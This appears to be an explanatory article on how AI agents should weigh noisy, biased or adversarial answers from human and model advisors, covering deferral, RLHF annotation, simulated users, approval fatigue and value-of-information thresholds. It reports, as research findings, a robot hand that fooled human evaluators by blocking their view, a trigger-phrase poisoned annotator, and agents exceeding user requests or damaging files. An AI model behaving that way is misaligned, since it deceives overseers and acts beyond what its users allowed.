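# Asking unreliable advisors: how AI systems should handle noisy, poor or misleading human answers

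## What does it mean to ask an oracle, and how can its answers go wrong?

Some AI systems can ask for help before they act. A program that sorts photographs can ask a person for a label, a search robot can ask its operator where to look next, and a coding assistant can ask its user or a larger model a question. Computer scientists often use the word "oracle" for whoever answers. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives a human annotator as the standard example. The name suggests that the answers are always right, and much of the early mathematics assumed they were. *Proactive learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) summarized the usual assumptions: the oracle was infallible, indefatigable, individual (there was only one) and insensitive to costs. Real advisors make mistakes, get tired, disagree with one another and charge for their time, and a few of them lie.

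In a hospital emergency department, a program might read each arriving patient's pulse, blood pressure and complaint, then decide who sees a doctor at once and who can wait. The program is the *agent*, the system with a decision to make. It may page a clinician, who is the *advisor*. Each page is a *query*, which the program can use to request a diagnosis, a comparison of two patients, a recommended action, or permission to send somebody home.

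A man comes in with mild chest pain and normal readings. The program estimates a 30% chance of an emergency and pages the clinician, who replies that he needs a doctor now. Under *deferral*, her answer settles the decision and the program no longer uses its 30% estimate. The alternative is to combine her answer with the readings. Deferral is simpler and keeps a person responsible, which a hospital may want, but it discards information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates the loss with a toy task in which the machine sees one yes-or-no feature of each case and the expert sees another. Even a perfect router, which picks the correct prediction whenever either party has it, still gets some cases wrong, because sometimes both parties are wrong and nobody combines the two features.

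### Five settings

Researchers have studied the problem in five settings, mostly with separate vocabularies.

In active learning, the agent is a model still in training that chooses which examples to have labelled. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the model trains on the labels collected so far, selects new examples from an unlabelled pool, sends them to the oracle, and repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. The usual assumptions are that every example has one true label, that the oracle returns it without noise, and that all examples cost the same to label. A triage program still in training would search old patient records and ask clinicians to classify the ones it is least certain how to classify.

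In learning to defer, the system asks the expert when a decision has to be made. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a "rejector" that decides, for each case, whether the classifier or the expert should make the prediction. If the case goes to the expert, the expert's answer is final.

Reinforcement learning agents act repeatedly and learn from reward. The standard algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying everything, which would be unsafe for a surgical robot. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead give the agent a *mentor*. At each step, the agent may query the mentor, who then demonstrates the action they would take in that situation. For example, a doctor might oversee AI surgeons and take over in difficult cases.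 The agent is meant to need the mentor less over time.

Chatbot developers collect human judgements in bulk, long before anyone uses the finished chatbot. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A "reward model" learns from many such comparisons to score replies, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual assumption that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is a hidden quality score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Under this assumption, annotators choose at random between equally good replies and almost always choose the better one when the gap in quality is wide. A bad answer is hard to undo because, by the time it matters, its effect on the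 model is mixed with the effects of thousands of others.

Finally, language-model agents can ask questions in the middle of a task. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan delivery routes or staff rosters from incomplete requests and must get the missing facts from an operator. For example, a request might not mention that one driver has to be back by 10:00. The advisor can also be another model. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a smaller model that does the work and consults a larger one when it "hits a decision it can't reasonably solve". The smaller model chooses when to consult the advisor but doesn't write the question. Instead, the server sends the advisor the full transcript, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation.

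### What makes an answer wrong

*Reliability* is the probability that an advisor's answer to a given kind of question is correct. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) writes it as P(m = y | x), where x is the case, y the truth and m the expert's answer. A cardiologist might be right about 95% of chest pains and 70% of rashes, so a single number can't describe her reliability across cases. Many models of preference feedback still use a single number, β, for each annotator. As Liu and colleagues explain, β multiplies the gap between the scores of the two options being compared. A high β means the annotator's choices track quality closely, and β = 0 means the annotator is guessing. Some newer models let β change with the type of prompt.

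The definition also needs a fact for the answer to match. There is a fact about whether the man is having a heart attack, but there may be no such fact about whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt, so two annotators who disagree about the reply may both have answered well. Gruber and colleagues therefore separate annotation error from plausible variation between people, and warn that the same data can contain both. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator can play. An annotator who acts as an extension of the designers errs by departing from what the designers would have said. One who serves as a source of evidence errs by getting the facts wrong. One who has authority as a representative of the public helps determine what the right output is, so the only errors left are slips such as pressing the wrong button.

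### How advisors fail

*Random noise* is the mildest failure, as when the clinician means to press "urgent" and hits the button beside it. *A Tight Composition Theorem for the Randomized Query Complexity of Partial Functions* (2020) defines a noisy oracle that returns the true bit with probability (1 + γ)/2, independently on every call. The oracle is always right when γ = 1, no better than a coin flip when γ = 0, and wrong more often than right when γ is negative. Because the errors are independent, a second call gives new information. The algorithm in *Learning-augmented Maximum Independent Set* (2024) uses this by asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer.

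Errors are seldom spread evenly across questions, though. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) analyses labellers whose error rate may rise to one half as a case approaches the boundary between two categories. Under the comparison formula for chatbots, choices between closely matched options are likewise almost coin flips. An agent has most reason to ask about hard cases, so a clinician's record over all patients is a poor guide to her accuracy on the few the program was unsure about.

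A *persistent error* recurs whenever the same question is asked. A clinician who learned an outdated rule about chest pain will apply it every time she is paged, so paging her again is useless. When such errors lean in one direction across many questions or many people, they are a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common biases in preference data: annotators see longer answers as more helpful, and they prefer fluent wrong answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of what developers treat as preference is weaker than a real preference, because people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. In the two datasets they examined, the resulting inconsistency leaned in one direction, so averaging would not remove it.

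Some advisors lack the competence to answer a question, and others lack the information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes the two, which is useful because a better display can supply missing information but does little for missing skill. In one of the paper's examples, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using human judgements of two-dimensional images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the annotators' viewpoint and the object, and they could not tell this from a real grasp. The agent's own behaviour caused the advisors' mistake. The paper describes a similar problem with chatbots, where training on human approval rewards a confident tone even when the content is false.

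Reliability also changes over time, a failure called *drift*. Mou and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and perhaps recovers for a while after lunch. A daily average would overstate her reliability at some hours and understate it at others. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same possibility for preference annotators and adds that the distortion may persist through the reward model into the finished system.

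An advisor can stay silent by abstaining or by omitting something. An advisor who *abstains* openly admits to not knowing. Yan and colleagues prove that if people abstain more often the closer a case is to a boundary, the agent can locate the boundary from the abstentions alone, without relying on the noisy labels. This fails if the abstention rate is flat in that region. *Omission* is harder to notice. Suppose the clinician truthfully answers a question about the man's pain but does not mention that he takes a drug that slows the pulse. Tang and colleagues found that people often leave out the fact that would repair a faulty plan.

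All of these advisors are trying to help, but *self-interested answers* serve the advisor's own ends. An annotator paid per item can earn more by hurrying, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* also notes that knowledge workers increasingly pass such work to a chatbot. A clinician with a full ward has a motive to answer "can wait". The damage is a side effect, and someone who knows the incentive can often guess the direction of the errors.

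An *adversarial answer* is one that the advisor chooses in order to make the agent do badly. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) give an advisor model the correct solution to each task and an instruction to help or to harm, while the agent sees only a "suggestion" from outside. A hostile advisor is more dangerous if it is competent, and also if it is patient, because it can answer correctly almost always and save its false answers for the cases that matter. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes a hypothetical annotator who prefers harmful replies only where a certain trigger phrase appears, which would barely change an overall accuracy score. Theorists therefore tend to make no assumption about how the adversary behaves and limit only the *corruption level*, which is the share or total number of answers it controls.

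One wrong answer rarely identifies its cause. Suppose the clinician says another patient can wait, and that patient collapses in the waiting room. The clinician may have made a slip, faced a hard case, followed an outdated rule, been tired after eleven hours on shift, or wanted to keep beds free. Any of these could have produced the same answer.

### Three facts that decide what the agent can do

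What an agent can do about bad answers depends on whether it knows how reliable the advisor is, whether it ever learns the truth, and whether it can ask anyone else.

An agent can manage even a terrible advisor if it knows the advisor's reliability, γ. An oracle with γ = −0.8 is exactly as useful as one with γ = 0.8, because the agent can reverse every answer. But the agent can't do this unless it knows the sign of γ. Earlier methods for using advice typically assumed a known and fixed reliability, as Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) point out in *Learning to Trust*, but this is a strong assumption in practice.

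A *verified outcome* is later evidence that shows whether an answer was right, such as a biopsy result or a program that passes its tests. Verified outcomes let the agent track how often an advisor is right, but they can be scarce. Mou and colleagues note that a deferral system observes the expert's correctness only on the cases it sent to the expert, and only if someone checks them afterwards. If the agent stops asking a tired radiologist, it may therefore never learn that her accuracy recovered after lunch. In triage, a patient wrongly sent home may go to a different hospital, so the first one may not learn of its mistake. In mathematics and coding, automatic checkers can often replace the human judge, an approach that Liu and colleagues cover under the name of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but no such checker exists for the tone of a condolence letter.

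With a second advisor, the agent can compare answers even if it never learns the correct one. Donmez and Carbonell have the agent choose the question and the advisor together, within a budget. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* covers several sources that differ in reliability, where the agent must learn how reliable each one is while it asks. Comparing answers helps only to the extent that the advisors make mistakes independently. Two clinicians who trained at the same school may have learned the same outdated rule, and the agent could then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

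The worst case is a single advisor of unknown reliability whose errors are persistent, when the agent has no verified outcomes to check her answers against. She gives the same answer each time she is asked, so the agent has no evidence that she is wrong beyond what it already believed.

### Regret and calibrated reliance

*Regret* over T decisions is a benchmark's expected total reward minus the agent's. The benchmark is usually the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions. Plaut and colleagues instead use the mentor's own policy, with agent and mentor starting from the same situation. They want regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The choice of benchmark makes a large difference when the advisor is fallible. A triage program with zero regret against its clinician does only as well as she does, mistakes included, so each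 month it may still lose patients whom the best possible triage would save. Tang and colleagues use "regret" for the loss that can still result from the safest available plan when a single fact is unknown. This regret is zero when one plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

*Calibrated reliance* means following advice to the degree that its reliability warrants. For the man with chest pain, the program started with a 30% probability that the case was urgent, and the clinician answered "urgent". If she is right 80% of the time in both urgent and non-urgent cases, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. If she were right 95% of the time, it would be 89%, and at 50% it would stay at 30% because her answer would carry no information. A program relies too much on advice if it becomes nearly certain whoever replies, and too little if it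 stays at 30% after hearing from an excellent clinician.

Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated a game of tag in which an agent chases a moving opponent and a higher score is better. An agent without advice averaged −10.7. An agent that always followed a rather poor advisor did worse, averaging −13.7, while one that weighed suggestions of the same poor quality by their true reliability averaged −8.0.

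## How unreliable are the people whom AI systems ask?

In the chest-pain example, the program could weigh the clinician's answer because it had her accuracy rate, which was 80%. Few real systems have such a figure for anyone they ask. Researchers have started to measure how people answer, and asking again would not fix many of the failures they find.

### Leaving out the fact that matters

Tang and colleagues tested their route and roster planners on Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. The operator who holds the missing facts answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" The researchers used an optimisation program to solve each task with and without each fact, and so found which facts change the best plan. They also wrote *twins*, facts that sound just as important but leave the best plan unchanged. In one task, vehicles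 1 and 2 must both return early, but only vehicle 1's deadline changes the plan.

For 22 of the tasks, 19 people played the operator over 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies to one planning agent. They were not experts in routing or staffing, so the researchers showed them the hidden facts and a check of whether each proposed plan would work. Ignorance therefore explains little of why their replies were often unhelpful. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the operator from a plain prompt did so in 7% of its replies.

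The researchers then built a calibrated simulator, which copies the rates at which people reject, give hints, make corrections and answer briefly. In the comparison below, a loss of 0 means the best possible plan and a loss of 1 means an unworkable one.

| | People | Plain simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
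| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

People disclosed slightly more facts per reply than the plain simulator did, in fewer words, but they tended to say "that's wrong" without explaining further. This isn't random noise, so repeating the same vague question would not average it away, though a more specific question might get a fuller answer. Even a bare rejection helps. With human operators, the plan was unworkable in 32.9% of sessions at first and in 7.6% after at most two revisions.

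The 43% comes from 19 people playing a role with a single agent, under a rule that may have encouraged short answers. The rule alone can't explain the gap, though, because it also applied to the plain simulator. A real dispatcher would have more at stake than these participants and probably less time.

Part of the problem is the questions that the models ask. The researchers ran four models on all 43 tasks with the calibrated simulator as operator. The models' first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. Three of the models uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant twins, so they barely preferred useful questions to useless ones. The fourth asked almost no questions. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol did not show even this small preference. It asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of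 the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

### What simulated users hide

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so most tests of agents that talk to users have a language model play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests about flights and shop orders. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give names and order numbers at once and stay polite when things went badly. About 29% of the human turns were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

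Simulated users can make an agent's success rate look too low as well as too high, so a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found both errors in *Lost in Simulation*. They sorted 18 retail tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated user, then gave the tasks to people. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of this difference may be chance, because each task had only five simulated runs, and tasks that score lowest in so few runs tend to score higher when repeated. But the results also depended on the simulator. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing one Claude model with another as the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated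 results also matched those of African American Vernacular English speakers less closely than those of Standard American English speakers, with average errors of 20.3 and 11.7 percentage points.

This is a serious problem for research on unreliable advisors. A study that uses a plain simulator tests the agent with an advisor that nearly always volunteers the correction, and an agent trained that way could learn to expect an explanation with every rejection. Large differences between conditions seem to hold with either simulator. In Ask2Decide, the first plan failed on 14 of 24 tasks with the plain simulator and 16 of 24 with the calibrated one, but on only one or two when the agent knew everything beforehand. Absolute success rates still need to be checked against people. Telling the simulator to act more human may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own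 findings, some of the simulator's habits moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Unlike an operator in Ask2Decide, who has a fact to pass on, an annotator who rates chatbot replies may have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*, a term from survey research. The idea comes from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people answered the same political questions almost at random from one interview to the next. Other answers are *constructed preferences*, which the annotator forms on the spot and which therefore depend on what the wording brings to mind, or *measurement artefacts*, which come from the task itself, as when somebody misreads the instructions. The remaining answers express genuine preferences, which may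 still be half formed.

To see how common inconsistent ratings are, the researchers searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where one annotator had rated very similar material more than once. They counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent (20%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (36%). The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because four of its seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, so some of the gaps were justified. The three pairs that meant the same thing are better evidence, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and zero to the same request worded differently.

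PRISM also contained 44 cases in which an annotator rated exactly the same prompt and reply inconsistently. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored an exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most preference data is meaningless.

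The inconsistency among PluriHarms annotators wasn't all random noise, although scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting look like it. Random noise would have left erratic and steady annotators with the same average rating, but the steadier half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the more erratic half did. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

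That is a large effect, but it doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are right. Someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale could account for part of the correlation. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the ratings. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that the erratic annotators weren't simply inattentive. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't solve the problem by recruiting a different sort of annotator.

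### Disagreement that isn't error

When two annotators judge the same items, developers usually report how often they agree. For comparisons of chatbot replies, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% on 300 samples and cites 60–75% for comparison. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, two annotators agreed on 78.3% of 23 pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.658. With only 23 pairs, a few different answers would change these figures. Agreement is higher when the question is factual. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three annotators labeled 120 software tools by what each could do, such as delete files or spend money, and their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on similar chance-corrected measures.

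How often annotators agree doesn't by itself show how often they are right. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that two annotators are each right with probability p and err independently. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 80% agreement implies that each is right about 89% of the time, and 60% agreement implies about 72%. But two people who never make a mistake and want different things in a fifth of cases would also agree 80% of the time. So could two people who share most of their mistakes and are right far less often than 89% of the time. In the *TaP* data, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could reflect better judgement or just similar training.

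Asking each annotator the same question again exposes people who answer at random, but not people who understand the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both can apply their reading consistently. When annotators read a question differently, the developer should rewrite it. If they read it the same way and still differ on a matter of taste, averaging their answers discards somebody's view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that developers differ on whether to preserve such disagreement or average it out, and often don't give their reasons.

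Even a seemingly objective check can give different results from human judgment. The automatic test in τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one. Zhou and colleagues found that the people playing the customer judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test to be successes, and about a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

### Do experts get worse when they are tired?

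The evidence that fatigue makes people less accurate is mixed. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Accuracy can also fall on easy tasks. In a dataset of simple photographs, the same researchers identified nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

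Hospital records show smaller differences. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports that radiologists' errors come on average nine hours into a shift. Major discrepancies rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight in MRI and CT angiography, but only from 0.13% to 0.14% in ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and CT. Working conditions may explain some of the variation. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where senior staff corrected no more reports at night than by day. The night staff there had fewer reports per hour, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift.

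The most careful test of decision fatigue found no evidence of it. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, analysed 231,076 calls to 174 nurses at a Swedish telephone triage service. Many earlier studies had compared different times of day, which can mislead because different patients call at different times. Andersson and colleagues instead used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap and calls reach nurses more or less at random. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average, and those on the afternoon shift for about 36 minutes. The more tired nurses were no more likely to fall back on their usual rating or to play safe by rating cases as more urgent, the two shortcuts that decision fatigue predicts. Comparing calls before and after breaks gave the same result. In every main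 test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

The study measured the ratings, not whether they were correct, so tired nurses may still have made more mistakes, rating some patients too high and others too low. But there is no good reason to design a triage program to assume that a clinician gets worse with every hour. When fatigue does cause errors, they cluster in time, and a second page five minutes later reaches the same tired person. Some agents therefore try to track an advisor's recent accuracy.

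### Approvals without examination

Coding agents routinely ask their users for permission to run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. Respondents to such surveys probably overstate how careful they are.

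Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests, but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. The high approval rate proves little, since most requests are harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces the requests, and the testers had none of their own work at risk, so ordinary users may well be more careful. They would have to be far more careful for their approval to be strong evidence that a command is safe. Suppose an agent sees a 10% chance that a command is dangerous, and its user approves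 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, the user's approval lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 9%. Approval from a reviewer who caught 90% of dangerous commands would lower it to about 1%.

Most of these errors are approvals, and asking more often seems to make them worse. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Their answers depended on the action, with 30 of 34 letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only seven letting it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have wanted the phone call, in which case approving it was no mistake. Other participants first wrote their own standing rules, and chose "ask me" for 81%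 of them. When the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the actions outside the task.

Reading an approval request carefully doesn't help if it says too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

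## When does an unreliable answer help, and when is it better not to ask?

An approval that lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 9% will seldom change what a coding agent does next. If the agent would have run the command anyway, the interruption achieved nothing. Decision theorists therefore value a question by how much the agent can expect the answer to improve its decision. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the *value of information*, to papers by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. The calculation is short if the agent knows how reliable its advisor is and reasons correctly. Real agents often meet neither condition, and then bad advice can leave them worse off than if they had never asked.

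### The value of a yes-or-no question

The triage program estimates a 30% chance that the man with chest pain is having an emergency. Suppose for now that making an emergency patient wait is as bad as rushing a patient who could have waited. Without help, the program lets him wait, which is right in 70% of cases like his. It can also page a clinician who is right with probability p, whether or not the case is an emergency. The program has an accurate value for p.

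If p is above one half and the clinician replies "can wait", she confirms what the program already meant to do. If she replies "urgent", the chance of an emergency is 0.3p / (0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)), by Bayes' rule. The program should change its decision only if this is more than one half, which requires 0.3p > 0.7(1 − p), or p > 0.7. In other words, the clinician has to be right more often than the program already is. If she is, the program should follow her answer, which raises its chance of being right from 0.7 to p. At p = 0.9 the gain is 20 percentage points, before accounting for any drawbacks of asking.

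| Clinician's reliability p | Chance of emergency after "urgent" | Chance of emergency after "can wait" | Program's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.65 | 44% | 19% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 63% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 79% | 90% |

Answers from a clinician who is right 65% of the time shift the program's estimate considerably, but never past one half. The program therefore has better information but makes the same decision.

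The last row shows a known liar, whose answers the program can reverse. This is worthwhile once p is below 0.3, so only advisors with p between 0.3 and 0.7 are not worth asking. Reversing a liar's answers works this well only when there are two options. With four equally likely options, an advisor who always names a wrong one only rules that one out, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%.

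For a single question, only the average of an advisor's possible reliabilities matters. Suppose the program's only information about the clinician is that she is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Her next answer has a 50% chance of being right, so it is useless, although it would be useful if the program had her actual rate.

In a hospital, leaving an emergency to wait is worse than an unnecessary examination. If it does ten times the harm, the program should call a doctor whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 30%, it would call one without asking anybody. The clinician can now change the decision only by saying "can wait", and only if that brings the chance below 9%, which takes a reliability above 0.81. At a reliability of 0.8, the chance falls to 9.7%, still just above the threshold. Deferring to her anyway would do as much harm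 as 0.74 unnecessary examinations per patient, compared with 0.70 for sending every such patient to a doctor.

The net benefit of asking is the gain from the answer minus the price of asking. Suppose again that both mistakes are equally bad, and that the right decision is worth $50 more than the wrong one. It is then worth paying up to $10 to page a clinician with p = 0.9, and up to $2.50 to page one with p = 0.75.

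### When an answer can do no harm

No figure in the table is below the 70% that the program achieves alone. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. If an agent updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best action from a fixed set, an answer never lowers its expected reward before costs. The agent could always ignore the answer and take the action it favours now, which would leave its expected reward unchanged. Choosing the best action for each possible answer can only match or exceed that.

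*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts the burden of asking from this gain. A question therefore has no positive value as information if its answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or how good its options are. Even a flawless expert can give such an answer, as *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) explains. Suppose a doctor who always picks the best treatment reports only how many of her patients recover. If the best treatment cures 80% of patients no matter which treatment it is, her report doesn't help the agent choose one.

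Many systems ask questions to reduce their uncertainty, which may not improve the decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two aims on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. Their system, REVOIR, lists five things the user might have meant and simulates the user's reply to each question it could ask. It asks only if the expected improvement in its final answer outweighs the reading and typing the question requires of the user. With a small language model, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that asked to reduce uncertainty went on to as many as nine questions and never scored above 0.54. This difference is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions. On a benchmark of cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR did about as well as an agent that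 always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

REVOIR also asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. With the highest word limits, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation without corrections, and 2.6 questions when users could make corrections, of which there were 1.3 per conversation. An agent has less reason to ask first when a mistake is easy to undo.

These users were simulated, and they told the truth. The researchers also tested an inattentive user who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR kept its advantage. But a brush-off is easier to handle than a wrong answer, because the agent can detect that the reply contains no new information.

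The guarantee that answers do no harm holds only if the agent has an accurate model of its advisor. Suppose the triage program estimates that the clinician is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%. It pages her and follows her advice, which lowers its accuracy from 70% to 60% even though she is right more often than not.

### A threshold for agents that bad advice can harm

Language models often fail the other condition too, because they do not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A fluent wrong answer in a model's input can lead it to abandon its own correct answer. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) presents a system that accounts for this. A central model answers a question and can read the answers of six other models. The system estimates how likely each advisor's answer is to be right, and how likely the central model is to be right alone.

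To make these estimates, BaRe-Mem runs each question and answer through the central model and records the model's internal activations as a numerical description of both. A regression then uses these descriptions and the identity of the source to predict whether the answer is correct. Every source starts at 50%. Each verified outcome changes the estimates, and early outcomes change them most. Because the question is one of the inputs, the same advisor can have a high estimate for science and a low one for logic puzzles.

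BaRe-Mem uses the estimates to reduce the attention that the central model gives to the weaker advisors, and to decide whether it should consult them at all. Four quantities settle that decision:

- k is the central model's accuracy alone on this kind of question.
- r is its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice.
- d is the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad.
- T is the highest reliability estimate among the advisors.

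With trustworthy advice the model is right with probability r, and with bad advice k − d. BaRe-Mem weights the two by T, so the expected accuracy of consulting is Tr + (1 − T)(k − d). Consulting pays if this is at least k. Subtracting k from both sides gives

T(r − k) ≥ (1 − T)d.

The left side is the expected gain from good advice and the right side is the expected loss from bad advice. They are equal at the threshold

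T* = d / (r + d − k).

The formula applies when good advice helps (r > k) and bad advice hurts (d > 0). If r is below k, the model should never consult the advisor. If d is zero, bad advice does no harm, so the model should consult the advisor whenever r is above k.

If r = 0.85 and d = 0.15, a model that is right 66% of the time on its own has a threshold of 0.15 / 0.34, or about 0.44. For a model that is right 80% of the time on its own, the threshold is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The stronger model needs a better advisor because it has less to gain from good advice and just as much to lose from bad advice.

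A model with 66% accuracy should listen to an advisor rated at 44% because it still uses its own judgement after bad advice and is right 51% of the time. The triage program needed a clinician who was right more often than itself because it did whatever the clinician said. An agent that copies its advisor has r = 1 and k − d = 0, so its threshold is k, which is 0.7 in the chest-pain case.

Feng and colleagues compare only accuracies and include no penalty for asking. A penalty c, measured in the same units as accuracy, would raise the threshold to (d + c) / (r + d − k). With a penalty of five percentage points, the weaker model's threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.59. The stronger model's rises from 0.75 to 1, so it would break even only with an advisor it rated infallible.

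### What happens as the advice gets worse

Feng and colleagues tested the system on nine sets of questions, replacing a growing share of the advisors' answers with fluent, relevant but wrong ones. On the six harder sets, which cover general knowledge, science, common sense, reasoning and language, the central model, Qwen3-14B, had the following accuracy, in per cent.

| Share of misleading advice | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
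|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Unweighted advice | 69.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Majority vote of the advisors | 64.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Weighted advice, always consulting | 75.6 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
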